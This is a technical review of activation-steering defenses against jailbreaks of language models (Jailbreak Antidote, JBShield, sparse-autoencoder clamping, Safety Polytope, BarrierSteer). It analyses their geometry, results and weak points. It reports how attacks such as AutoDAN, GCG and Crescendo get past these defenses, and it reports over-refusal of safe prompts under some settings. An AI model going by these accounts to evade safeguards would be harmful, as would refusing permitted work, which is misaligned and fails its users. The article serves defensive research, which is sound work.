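| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1% | 78.0% | 51.9% | 86.6% | 26.6% |

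Jailbreak Antidote raises the DSR on every model with little or no drop in win rate. SemanticSmoothLLM is slightly better at stopping attacks on one model and clearly better on another, but it makes answers much worse on all of them. Shen and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more from Jailbreak Antidote because they can encode more safety information, but size explains little in these results. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 does slightly better than the 72-billion-parameter one, and Llama-3-8B does far better than Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same size and architecture.

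Win rates slightly above 50% don't show that the defense improves answers. A perplexity filter, which blocks odd-looking prompts and leaves the others alone, also scored up to 52.2%, so differences of two or three points are probably noise. The paper also doesn't describe a separate set of prompts for choosing among the 20 strengths. If the researchers chose the strength using the test results, the figures are somewhat optimistic.

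The table above leaves out Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B because the published paper gives them almost identical results. For both, the DSR rises from 29.2% to 71.8%. The DSRs for all six rival defenses are also identical, as are all the win rates except one (50.7% and 50.8%). Two unrelated models would not produce this by chance, so most likely someone copied one model's figures into the other's row. That leaves usable results for at most eight models.

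AlpacaEval is also a weak test of over-refusal, because few of its instructions resemble harmful ones. An example in the appendix shows how narrow the useful range of $\alpha$ can be. With no shift, the model answered a harmful request disguised by the past tense, describing how people used to write and send anonymous racist letters. At $\alpha = 0.28$ it refused that request but still wrote a harmless letter celebrating a colleague's marriage, and at $\alpha = 0.51$ it refused both.

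### Is safety information concentrated in 5% of the coordinates?

Shen and colleagues conclude that models encode safety information sparsely. They varied the share of coordinates they adjusted and also tried random coordinates, but they didn't rescale the direction after masking it, so these variants also differ in the length of the shift. The third column below gives that length relative to the full direction at the same $\alpha$, assuming the entries of $d$ follow a normal distribution.

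| Coordinates adjusted | Number out of 4,096 | Relative length of shift | Reported effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 4,096 | 1 | Win rate drops sharply |
| Largest 5% | 205 | 0.53 | Much safer, little loss of quality |
| Largest 1% | 41 | 0.29 | Good balance |
| Largest 0.5% | 20 | 0.22 | No meaningful gain in safety |
| Random 5% | 205 | 0.22 | Usually worse than the largest 5% |

The real entries have a longer tail than a normal distribution, so the masked shifts are somewhat longer than this. But adjusting every coordinate is still a much stronger push, which could explain the drop in win rate even if the 5% have no special role. The smallest mask may also have failed only because its push was too weak.

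A fairer comparison varies $\alpha$ and measures how much quality each variant loses for a given DSR. Jailbreak Antidote reports that adjusting 5% of the coordinates then performs almost identically to adjusting all of them on Llama-3.1-8B, though it reports a better balance for small masks across several models. So a defender can get the benefit from a small share of the coordinates, but the other 95% may still carry safety information. PCA also gives large entries to any coordinate that varies a lot, whether or not the variation has to do with safety.

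### The same shift for every prompt

Jailbreak Antidote has no detection step, so it shifts a harmless request, such as one for a recipe, by the same vector as a jailbreak. At the layer where the shift first happens, all states therefore keep their positions relative to one another, and the jailbreak is no easier to distinguish from the recipe request. Both move closer to the region where the later layers produce a refusal. Geometrically, this is equivalent to leaving the states in place and moving the edge of that region towards them.

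This works as long as jailbreaks are closer to the edge than harmless prompts. That fits Shen and colleagues' finding that attacks sit between the harmful and harmless clusters in deeper layers, and it explains why the harmless letter eventually crosses the edge.

### JBShield: detect two concepts, then shift

In *JBShield* (USENIX Security 2025), Zhang, Zhai and colleagues add a detection step. Their method uses two directions, which they call concepts. The toxic concept is the main difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and the jailbreak concept is the main difference between jailbreak prompts and plain harmful ones. They argue that the model still recognizes harm in a jailbreak prompt but that the jailbreak concept overrides that recognition. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the harmfulness signal stays high during some jailbreaks.

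To calibrate the defense against one type of attack, the defender needs 30 harmless, 30 harmful and 30 jailbreak prompts. For each concept, the defender picks the layer at which the two relevant groups have the lowest average cosine similarity. The defender then pairs prompts from the two groups at random, subtracts one last-token state from the other in each pair, and takes the leading singular vector of the 30 differences (roughly, the direction they have most in common). Unlike Jailbreak Antidote's PCA, this method uses the prompts' labels.

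Let $v_t$ and $v_j$ be the toxic and jailbreak directions, and let $\bar h_b$ and $\bar h_h$ be the average harmless and harmful states at the relevant layers. For a new prompt, JBShield computes two cosine similarities:

$$s_t = \cos(h - \bar h_b,\ v_t), \qquad s_j = \cos(h - \bar h_h,\ v_j)$$

It flags the prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. Each threshold is the value that maximizes the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on the calibration groups.

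A cosine threshold defines a cone. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the toxic cone contains every state within 60 degrees of $v_t$, measured from the average harmless state. JBShield treats a prompt as a jailbreak if its states lie in both cones, and any other prompt as acceptable. The size of the deviation doesn't matter, so a state very close to the harmless average can fall inside the toxic cone if it deviates in the right direction.

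If JBShield flags a prompt, it adds $\delta_t v_t$ to the hidden states at the first layer and subtracts $\delta_j v_j$ at the second. Here $\delta_t$ is the difference between the average components of harmful and harmless prompts along $v_t$, and $\delta_j$ is the corresponding difference between jailbreak and harmful prompts along $v_j$.

The subtraction brings the average jailbreak exactly back to the average harmful prompt along $v_j$. The addition usually overshoots the harmful average along $v_t$. If harmless prompts average 1 along $v_t$ and harmful ones 4, then $\delta_t = 3$, and a jailbreak with a component of 3.5 ends up at 6.5. Unlike a projection, the correction doesn't depend on how far the state is from the region, and JBShield doesn't check where the state lands.

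### How well the detector works

Across nine attacks and five models, the detector averaged 0.95 in accuracy and 0.94 in F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Zhang and colleagues report 0.62 and 0.75 for Llama Guard, a separate model trained to recognize harmful content.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The paper describes a test with equal numbers of harmless and jailbreak prompts, where a detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 0.50, yet it reports 0.00 for several rival detectors. Their "accuracy" seems to be the share of jailbreaks caught, since their F1 scores match what that share would give with no false alarms. If so, Llama Guard's accuracy on an evenly split test could be as high as $(0.62 + 1)/2 = 0.81$.

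The 0.95 also measures recognition of known attacks, because the researchers calibrated JBShield separately for each attack. On Mistral-7B, accuracy mostly stayed above 0.84 when they calibrated it on one attack and tested it on another. The exception was Puzzler, which gives the model indirect clues instead of the request itself, where accuracy was around 0.75 and F1 fell below 0.2. Zhang and colleagues suspect a higher rate of false alarms.

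JBShield raised many false alarms in another test. Zhang and colleagues took 850 AutoDAN jailbreak prompts and replaced the harmful request with a harmless one, so JBShield should detect the jailbreak concept but not the toxic one. It correctly let through 91% to 97% of these prompts on three models, but only 19% on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. The drop is large, although the researchers call it slight. On those two models, the "toxic" direction mostly responds to something in the template.

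JBShield's interpretation of the directions supports the same conclusion. It identifies the vocabulary words that align best with each concept. In Mistral-7B, the toxic concept from plain harmful prompts matches "caution" and "warning". The toxic concept from AutoDAN prompts matches "character" and "persona" best, with "caution" ranked below them.

Zhang and colleagues report that the full defense reduced the average ASR from 61% to 2%, although their individual results average 2.6%. For five of the nine attacks, they generated new prompts against the defended model. Mistral-7B remained the most vulnerable model, with an average ASR of 10% and an ASR of 36% under GCG. Both shifts contribute to the defense, since the average ASR rose to 12% without the toxic shift and 13% without the jailbreak shift. MMLU accuracy fell by less than 2%, as expected, because the defense leaves unflagged prompts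 alone.

### Neurons are not coordinates

Shen and colleagues call the coordinates they adjust "neurons", but the word usually refers to the units of the feed-forward network in each layer of a language model. Such a neuron computes a number $a$ from the hidden state and adds $a\,w$ to the hidden state, where $w$ is a fixed vector with an entry for every coordinate. One neuron can therefore change all the coordinates at once, and each coordinate is a sum of contributions from thousands of neurons and from other parts of the model. Vicuna-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer but only 4,096 coordinates.

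Researchers have looked for neurons responsible for safety, but rarely to clamp them at run time. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) describes adjusting such neurons to produce refusals, but only to create training data. The final defense fine-tunes the neurons, which changes the model's weights.

Disabling neurons that look harmful can make a model less safe. In a case study in *NeuroBreak* (2025), an expert disabled neurons aligned with harmful content in all layers of a model, and its safety score under AutoDAN attacks fell from 0.66 to 0.5. The expert concluded that some of these neurons support others that help the model refuse. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly reports that suppressing features that represent harm also suppresses features that drive refusal, and that adversarial suffixes have much the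 same effect.

### Clamping a single refusal feature

The features in that last study come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to express a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. The encoder turns $h$ into a list of feature values $z$, and the decoder reconstructs $h$ by multiplying each feature's vector $w_i$ by its value $z_i$ and adding the results to a constant. Researchers hope that individual features have clearer meanings than coordinates or neurons do.

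O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) report the best-documented safety experiment of this kind in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features, 32 of them active per token, on the sixth layer of Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. To find candidates, they recorded which features were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They then amplified candidates on 250 test questions and chose feature 22373, which raised refusals of unsafe prompts most consistently.

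Clamping here means fixing the feature at a constant value $c$, not keeping it within a limit. Because the researchers also add back whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, the effect on the hidden state is

$$h' = h + (c - z_i)\,w_i$$

For most tokens, the clamp adds nearly the same vector, $c\,w_i$, much like Jailbreak Antidote. The push can adapt to the state by shrinking as the feature becomes more active, but with only 32 of 24,576 features active per token, the average feature is active on about one token in 770.

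The results below include a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. The refusal rates are for WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, many of them adversarial. Crescendo is an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns.

| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Crescendo ASR | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
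| No intervention | 58.33% | 6.03% | 55.92% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| System prompt | 69.50% | 18.10% | 29.36% | 68.00% | 83.50% |
| Feature fixed at 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 42.74% | 58.62% | 69.98% |
| Feature fixed at 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 32.58% | 35.98% | 35.56% |

The clamp makes the model refuse more often, but not more selectively. The gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe prompts is 52 percentage points without the clamp, 50 with the feature clamped at 10, and 28 with it clamped at 12. Against Crescendo, the system prompt worked better than either clamp and barely lowered benchmark scores.

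The loss of accuracy is more surprising than the extra refusals. At 12, Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, even though O'Brien and colleagues found no case of it refusing a benchmark question. They suspect that the features behind refusal are entangled with general abilities. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that a large constant push at an early layer disrupts everything after it.

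### More features, and a decision about when to use them

Later work suggests that the choice of feature was part of the problem. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compare the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak wrapped around it. They look only at the tokens of the request, select features whose values the wrapper changes consistently, and shift these back by the average change. They tested this on four models and thirteen attacks and found that stopping jailbreaks often takes tens to hundreds of features. They think earlier attempts failed partly because they used only a handful.

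Their method balanced safety and usefulness better than adding an average difference computed directly from the hidden states. It did so on all four models, including against attack types they had left out when selecting features. The main drawback was that models followed ordinary instructions less well.

Assogba and colleagues also prove that the autoencoder isn't needed at run time. If the defender adds a fixed amount $\Delta_i$ to each selected feature, the decoder turns this into

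$$h' = h + \sum_i \Delta_i w_i$$

The sum doesn't depend on the prompt, so the defender can compute it once. The defense again adds one vector to every state except those of special formatting tokens. Any advantage over Jailbreak Antidote must therefore come from a better vector rather than a more selective correction.

*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the correction depend on the prompt. It lets the model begin an answer, then finds the features that contribute most to that beginning. On a second run, it sets these features to zero and raises a fixed set of refusal features for the first few tokens. This may avoid the problem the *NeuroBreak* expert had, because it targets features that produce the harmful answer rather than those that recognize harm in the request.

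Ding and colleagues tested their method on Qwen3.5-4B-Base with 900 harmful requests disguised as plausible tasks, such as running a crowdfunding campaign. Harmful responses fell from 90.3% to 26.3%, and explicit refusals rose from 3.7% to 63.7%. A version of O'Brien and colleagues' method left 65.0% of responses harmful and turned another 19.0% into degenerate text. However, Ding and colleagues had adapted that method to their own autoencoders and had revised the requests to get harmful answers from this model. The model also lacked the safety training that O'Brien and colleagues' original experiment built on.

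The most useful comparison from Ding and colleagues is between the same correction with and without a detector. Applied to every prompt, the correction changed 26.4% of the outputs it was not meant to affect and lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 50.0% to 45.4%. They then added a detector that compares the prompt's average feature values with a pattern typical of harmful prompts and applies the correction only when the resulting score exceeds a threshold. Unwanted changes fell to 0.1% and accuracy recovered to 49.9%, while the rate of harmful responses rose only from 26.3% to 26.7%.

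## Safety Polytope: a region bounded by learned flat surfaces

Safety Polytope (SaP), which Chen and colleagues presented at ICML in July 2025, learns an explicit safe region from labeled examples of safe and unsafe text. The region has around 30 flat boundaries, called facets. If a hidden state crosses any of them while the model is writing, SaP searches for a nearby state inside the region. Jailbreak Antidote and JBShield, by contrast, rely on one or two directions and don't check where the corrected state ends up.

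### Safety as a list of inequalities

A linear inequality $\langle\varphi, z\rangle \le \xi$ cuts space in two along a flat surface. The vector $\varphi$ is perpendicular to the surface, and the threshold $\xi$ sets its position. A polytope is the set of points that satisfy several such inequalities at once:

$$S = \{z : \langle\varphi_k, z\rangle \le \xi_k \ \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, K\}$$

In two dimensions, three inequalities can define a triangle and four can define a square. Activation Boundary Defense also uses a polytope, a cube whose facets always line up with the coordinate axes, whereas SaP learns the orientation of each facet.

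Many textbooks reserve the word "polytope" for bounded regions, but SaP's region is unbounded. Bounding a region in $d$ dimensions requires at least $d+1$ facets, so 30 facets are too few in a space with thousands of dimensions. A state can therefore satisfy every inequality and still be unlike anything the model normally computes.

The idea comes from constrained Markov decision processes, a framework for agents that seek reward while keeping certain costs below fixed limits. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Two of SaP's three authors had already worked on inferring unknown limits from examples. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses examples of simulated drivers turning left or right safely to infer constraints that also keep a car safe when it has to go straight.

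Their method comes with a proof, which depends on the limits applying to expected costs. If one driving policy has an expected cost of 2, another has 4 and the limit is 5, then tossing a coin to choose between them has an expected cost of 3, which is within the limit. Any mixture of safe policies is therefore safe, and so is everything in the smallest convex region that contains the demonstrations. A list of linear inequalities describes that region exactly.

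SaP keeps the inequalities, but the proof does not carry over, because averaging two hidden states is not equivalent to choosing randomly between two policies. The midpoint between two states that produce harmless answers may itself produce a harmful one. Lindner and colleagues also assume that costs are linear in known features, while SaP has to learn its features. Copying their construction exactly would fail here because, in thousands of dimensions, a new harmless state would almost never fall inside the smallest convex region around earlier ones, so the defense would flag nearly everything. SaP instead fits a fixed number of facets to both safe and unsafe examples.

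### Training the facets

Write $v_k(z) = \langle\varphi_k, z\rangle - \xi_k$ for the amount by which a point $z$ violates facet $k$. It is positive outside the facet and negative inside. The loss comes from Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues, in *Large-Margin Convex Polytope Machine*, who designed it to enclose one class of examples and leave the other outside. Without its regularization terms, it is

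$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{safe } z}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[m + v_k(z)\big]_+ \ +\ \sum_{\text{unsafe } z} \big[m - \max_k v_k(z)\big]_+$$

where $[x]_+$ means $\max(x, 0)$ and $m$ is a safety margin. A safe example adds to the loss for every facet that it doesn't clear by at least $m$. An unsafe example adds nothing as long as it violates some facet by at least $m$, and it doesn't matter which one.

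Suppose there are two facets and $m = 1$. A safe example with violations of −2 and −0.5 contributes $0 + 0.5$, because it clears the second facet by only half the margin. An unsafe example with violations of 0.3 and −4 contributes $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. Training on the unsafe example adjusts only the facet it violates.

This asymmetry suits the problem because an answer that helps with either fraud or violence is unacceptable. A single plane can often separate two classes in high dimensions, but Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the margin may be very small when the outside class consists of several clusters. Giving each cluster its own plane widens the margins, which should help in classifying new examples.

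Training tends to get stuck with a few facets catching all the outside examples and the rest catching none. To prevent this, Kantchelian and colleagues track the entropy of the assignment, which is 0 if one facet catches every example and reaches its maximum of $\log_2 K$ if all $K$ facets catch equal shares. When the entropy is too low, their algorithm assigns some examples to underused facets. SaP includes an entropy term in its loss for the same purpose.

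### The concept encoder

SaP doesn't apply the inequalities to the hidden state itself. A concept encoder first turns the state into 16,384 features:

$$f(h) = \text{ReLU}(Wh + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a penalty on the size of the features encourages most of them to be zero for any given state. As with sparse autoencoders, researchers hope these features correspond to recognizable concepts. Training adjusts the encoder and the facets together. In the version of SaP that Tran and colleagues trained for Qwen2-1.5B, the encoder has about 25.2 million of the 25.7 million trainable parameters.

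The facets are flat in feature space but can fold in the space of hidden states. For example, if a hidden state is a single number $h$ with two features, $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$, the features add up to $|h|$. A facet that requires their sum to be at most 1 gives the safe region $-1 \le h \le 1$. A facet that requires their sum to be at least 1 is also flat in feature space, but it gives a safe region with two separate pieces, $h \le -1$ and $h \ge 1$, which are equally close to $h = 0$.

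The safe region in the space of hidden states is not necessarily convex, and there may be more than one nearest safe state. Tran and colleagues describe SaP as limited to linear boundaries, but the boundaries are linear only in feature space.

### Correcting the state at each token

When a hidden state violates a facet, SaP looks for the smallest change that satisfies all of them:

$$h' = \arg\min_{z} \|z - h\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \langle\varphi_k, f(z)\rangle \le \xi_k \ \text{ for all } k$$

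Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the total absolute change. SaP checks the state at every token the model generates and changes only states that violate a facet.

When a state violates several facets, correcting for them one at a time may not work. In a two-dimensional example without the encoder, the constraints are $x \le 3$ and $x + 2y \le 5$. The state $(4, 2)$ violates the first by 1 and the second by 3. Moving it straight to the surface $x = 3$ gives $(3, 2)$, where $x + 2y$ is 7 and still too large. Moving it straight to the other surface gives $(3.4, 0.8)$, where $x$ is still too large. Measured by the sum of the absolute changes in $x$ and $y$, the nearest point that satisfies both constraints is the corner $(3, 1)$, at a distance of 2. The corner is also the nearest such point in straight-line distance.

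Finding such corners exactly among 30 facets, through an encoder with folds, would be slow. SaP therefore replaces the hard limits with a penalty for violating them and takes a limited number of gradient steps. In the example, each step moves the state against the sum of the $\varphi$ vectors of the violated facets, which is $(1, 0) + (1, 2) = (2, 2)$. With a step size of 0.1 and no term for distance, the state moves like this:

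| Steps taken | State | Excess over $x \le 3$ | Excess over $x + 2y \le 5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (4, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | (3.8, 1.8) | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | (3.4, 1.4) | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | (3, 1) | 0 | 0 |

If the defender stops after three steps, the state is closer to the region but still outside both facets. SaP can also leave the state outside its safe region, so the corrected state isn't guaranteed to be safe even by SaP's own definition.

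Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem in robotics. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, they added a layer to a controller that changes each action as little as possible to respect physical limits. They first modeled the limits with a neural network and enforced them with a penalty and gradient descent, as SaP does. This corrected unsafe actions, but it was slow and numerically unstable, needed careful tuning, and could stop at a local optimum. They then switched to limits that are linear in the action and assumed that at most one is active at a time, which gives an exact one-line formula for the correction. That assumption would be risky for SaP because a jailbroken state may violate several facets at once, as in the example above.

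It's unclear how much the approximation weakens the defense in practice. Tran and colleagues tested their own copy of SaP on Gemma-2-9B with 100 gradient steps per correction. When they raised the penalty weight from 1 to 20, the ASR stayed between 8.0% and 8.5%. A heavier penalty should have lowered the ASR if unfinished corrections were the main problem. More likely, the remaining attacks either violate no facet or lead to harmful text from a state that SaP counts as safe.

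### Results on nine attacks

Chen and colleagues trained the facets on strings from the three attack methods that worked best, then tested the defense on nine methods, six of which were not used in training.

| Model | ASR, no defense | ASR, SaP | Share of successful attacks removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 98% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 94% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 57% |

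The defense looks most impressive on Ministral, where it cut the attack success rate from 55.77% to 3.25%, but some of that drop comes from breaking the model's answers rather than steering it to refuse. Chen and colleagues found that Ministral's corrected outputs were often incoherent under attack, and incoherent text counts as a successful defense because it isn't harmful. This may be acceptable to a defender, since a user who sends a jailbreak has little claim to a well-written reply. But it means the corrected states weren't ordinary safe states. This can happen because the region is open in most directions, so only the distance penalty keeps the corrected state near states the model can use.

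MMLU accuracy barely changed on any of the three models. This is good evidence that SaP seldom interferes with harmless questions of that kind. It's weaker evidence about how corrections affect long answers, because a multiple-choice answer is only a letter, so a per-token correction has very few chances to do damage.

The attacks in the original test were new, but the harmful requests inside them may not have been, which seems to matter. When Tran and colleagues retested SaP on requests it hadn't trained on, the ASR was 23.91% on Ministral-8B, 6.88% on Llama2-7B (no better than without a defense) and 5.35% on Qwen2-1.5B. An adaptive attack in the retest succeeded about as often with SaP as without it. The ASR on Qwen was lower than in the original test, so the two experiments must differ in more than the choice of requests.

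### How many facets, and what they respond to

Chen and colleagues varied the number of facets in SaP from 1 to 60 using BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers labeled with 14 kinds of harm. The defense stopped improving at around 20 to 30 facets, and accuracy at telling safe from unsafe examples leveled off at around 30 to 40. One facet is the same as a single linear classifier on the features, so the improvement up to 20 or so suggests that one boundary isn't enough to describe "unsafe". Extra facets beyond that did no obvious harm. Kantchelian and colleagues had also found that adding facets didn't lead to overfitting on other data, such as handwritten digits and malicious web addresses.

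Different facets also respond to different kinds of harm, such as child abuse, fraud or misinformation. Chen and colleagues trained the facets with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", then found this pattern by checking which facets the examples in each of the 14 categories violated. The violated facet gives a defender a hint about what is wrong with the answer, which a single safety score doesn't provide.

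I don't find this specialization surprising, given the loss. Each unsafe example trains only the facet it violates most, and the entropy term spreads the examples across facets, so training is a kind of clustering, and subject matter is an obvious way for text to cluster. The specialization also doesn't mean that every facet has a distinct role. In later experiments with randomly initialized facets, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* that the extra facets for discrimination and violence mostly duplicated existing ones. As the number of facets grew, unsafe examples violated more of them, while accuracy stayed flat.

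### The more accurate classifier was a worse guide

Chen and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural network to separate safe from unsafe states. On Llama2 it was 97.28% accurate, compared with 91.24% for the polytope. But when they corrected states by following the network's gradient in the same way, it was a worse defense than the polytope.

An accurate classifier can still be a poor guide for corrections. It only has to label the states the model produces correctly, whereas a correction starts at one of those states and follows the classifier's slope into regions that may have no training examples. If the slope there is misleading, the search can find a small change that alters the classifier's label without changing the model's answer. Image classifiers have the same weakness, since tiny changes to the pixels can alter the predicted label while the picture looks the same to a person.

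A second possible cause is that the correction follows the classifier's slope, which may be almost zero when the predicted probability is near 0 or 1. Suppose the network turns a score $s$ into a probability with the usual S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The slope is 0.25 at $s = 0$ but only about 0.00005 at $s = 10$, where the state is classified as unsafe with a probability of almost 1. The correction would then be weakest for the states that need it most. The violation of a facet doesn't flatten out in this way, because its slope in feature space is $\varphi_k$ everywhere.

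Neither explanation has direct evidence in this case, and the first could apply to SaP's encoder too. But curved boundaries can't be the whole problem, because Tran and colleagues later got better corrections than SaP's from neural networks trained with a loss much like the polytope's. In practice, detection accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a safe region, so a defender has to run the correction and look at the answers.

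### Cones instead of planes

In a July 2026 paper, Uehara and colleagues studied the shape and number of the boundaries. They trained a separate set of facets for each of the 14 BeaverTails categories and replaced SaP's encoder with a sparse autoencoder. Before training, they grouped the unsafe examples into clusters and set one facet to face each cluster.

With random starting directions on Qwen2-1.5B, the best number of facets per category ranged from 5 to 25. With the autoencoder, it fell to 2 in ten of the 14 categories and to between 3 and 5 in the others. On the larger Qwen3.5-9B, the best number was 2 in 12 of the 13 categories with results, and accuracy ranged from 94.9% to 99.0%. Uehara and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that the boundary of each kind of harm has a simple linear description once the features are good enough.

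There are reasons to be cautious about the figure of two facets per category. The researchers chose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the next one. The score normally requires at least two clusters, so this method could not have selected one facet, which might have worked as well. With the smaller number of facets, accuracy on Qwen2-1.5B was lower than with the best random start in nine of the 14 categories, and for child abuse it fell from 93.1% to 83.3%. Two facets for each of 14 categories also makes 28, about as many as Chen and colleagues needed for all the categories together. Few planes therefore suffice for each kind of harm, but a complete defense would probably need as many as before.

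The other change was to replace each facet with a cone around a cluster of unsafe states. A cone has a tip $a$, an axis $\hat\varphi$ of length 1 and an opening angle $\alpha$, measured from the axis. A point $z$ is unsafe if it lies inside any cone, which is the case when

$$\langle z - a,\ \hat\varphi\rangle - \|z - a\|\cos\alpha > 0$$

JBShield's cosine thresholds also define cones, but here training sets the tip, axis and angle. With the tip at the origin, the axis along $x$ and an angle of 45 degrees, the point $(3, 1)$ scores $3 - 3.16 \times 0.71 \approx 0.76$ and is unsafe, while $(1, 3)$ scores about −1.24 and is safe. A flat facet at $x = 0$ would flag both as unsafe. At 90 degrees the cosine is zero, so the cone becomes that flat facet.

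Cones were hard to train because they tended to open all the way. When the axis points in a poor direction, widening the angle is the easiest way to catch more unsafe examples, but a wide cone gives little information about how to improve the axis. Accuracy fell as low as 53.5% in one category, barely better than guessing. Uehara and colleagues solved this by training the axis first, then the angle, then both together, which kept accuracy at 93% or more in every category.

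Cones are only slightly more accurate than flat facets. In a test on all categories together, with 36 boundaries, cones were 95.6% accurate and flat facets 94.0%. Cylinders reached 95.0% in the same test, even though 27 of the 36 had shrunk to a radius of zero, leaving only their flat ends. Uehara and colleagues attribute the flat facets' lower score to $\varphi$ vectors of very unequal length, which they had normalized for cones and cylinders. So most of the gap probably comes from normalization rather than shape. When they trained one category at a time on Qwen3.5-9B, cones did better in five categories, flat facets did better in five, and two were tied. The best training schedule also produced cones with an average angle of 87 degrees, which are almost flat.

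These results all concern classification. Uehara and colleagues didn't correct any states or test any jailbreaks, and given Chen and colleagues' result with the neural network, a gain of a point or two in accuracy is a weak reason to expect better corrections. They also tried the flat facets as a filter on 482 prompts to Qwen2-1.5B. The share of harmful prompts blocked rose from 82.4% to 84.1%, but the share of helpful ones allowed through fell from 96.5% to 89.3%, which is a poor trade. Their choice of layer would also be a problem for correction. They read the states at the models' last layer because later layers generally gave better accuracy in the chat-tuned models, but a state corrected there passes through no further layers before the model picks its next word.

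## BarrierSteer: curved boundaries and control theory

BarrierSteer, which Tran and colleagues posted in February 2026 and revised in May, follows the same plan as Safety Polytope (SaP), but uses neural networks to define its boundary, so the boundary can curve. It also calculates the correction directly with a formula from control theory, whereas SaP has to search for it.

### Control barrier functions

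Engineers use control barrier functions to keep moving systems such as cars and robots within safe limits. Suppose a car must stay at least 5 meters from a wall, and let $b$ be its distance from the wall minus 5. Then $b$ is positive at a safe distance, zero at the limit and negative when the car is too close. A controller that waits until $b$ reaches zero will brake too late. A control barrier function therefore limits how fast $b$ may fall, and the limit gets stricter as $b$ shrinks:

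$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, b$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, a car 25 meters from the wall has $b = 20$ and may approach at up to 10 meters per second. At 7 meters it may approach at only 1 meter per second, and at 5 meters it may not approach at all. If the car is too close, say at 3 meters, then $b = -2$ and it has to back away at 1 meter per second or more.

If the condition holds at every moment, then $b(t) \ge b(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$. A car that starts at a safe distance therefore keeps a safe distance. A car that starts too close moves back towards the limit, and its violation shrinks by a factor of at least $e^{\alpha}$ per unit of time. The controller lets the driver's command through if it meets the condition, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does.

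To apply this to a language model, Tran and colleagues treat the hidden state at layer 20 as the car's position and each token as one unit of time. The driver's command becomes the change from the previous token's hidden state to the current one, $u_0 = h_t - h_{t-1}$.

### Learning the barriers

Nobody knows the formula for $b$ in a language model, so BarrierSteer learns it. By default it trains four neural networks, each of which turns a hidden state into a single number $b_k(h)$. A state counts as safe if all four numbers are zero or positive. The training loss is

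$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{safe } h}\ \sum_{k} \big[-b_k(h)\big]_+ \ +\ \lambda \sum_{\text{unsafe } h} \big[\min_k b_k(h) + \varepsilon\big]_+$$

As in SaP's loss, a safe state must satisfy every barrier, while an unsafe state must fail at least one, here by a margin $\varepsilon$. BarrierSteer's four networks for Qwen2-1.5B have 23.6 million parameters in total, slightly fewer than the 25.7 million in SaP's module, so its better results on that model don't come from extra parameters.

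For training, Tran and colleagues used 320 of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests, each in versions produced by nine attack methods. They let the model answer, had a classifier label each answer, and gave every token in the answer that label. This produced about 2.75 million labeled states per model. The share labeled unsafe ranged from 54% for Ministral-8B to under 4% for Llama-2-7B, which rarely complied.

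Labeling every token this way can make sense even for a harmless word like "Sure", because the state behind it is different after a jailbreak than after a question about cooking. A more serious limitation than the labeling is that the safe examples are also answers to attack prompts, probably mostly refusals. The networks apparently weren't trained on ordinary conversations, so whether they classify one as safe depends on how well they generalize.

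### Computing the correction

If every $b_k(h_t)$ is at least zero, BarrierSteer leaves the state alone. Otherwise it looks for the movement $u$ closest to the original one that meets the barrier condition:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_0\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \langle\nabla b_k(h_t),\, u\rangle + \alpha\, b_k(h_t) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } k$$

The corrected state is $h'_t = h_{t-1} + u^*$. The gradient $\nabla b_k$ points in the direction in which $b_k$ rises fastest. With a curved boundary, this direction varies, so the direction of the correction depends on the state. For a round region, for example, the gradient points towards the middle from every side.

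A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is called a quadratic program. With only one barrier it has a closed form. Writing $g$ for $\nabla b(h_t)$,

$$h'_t = h_t + \frac{\big[-\langle g, u_0\rangle - \alpha\, b(h_t)\big]_+}{\|g\|^2}\; g$$

This is the formula for projecting onto a region with one flat boundary, applied to the movement instead of the state. A simple example shows why the difference matters. Let $b(h) = 0.5 - h_1$, so that a state is safe if its first coordinate is at most 0.5, and let $\alpha = 0.01$. The barrier condition then says that the first coordinate may change by at most $0.01 \times b(h_t)$.

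| | Leaving the region | Moving further away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous first coordinate | 0 | 2 |
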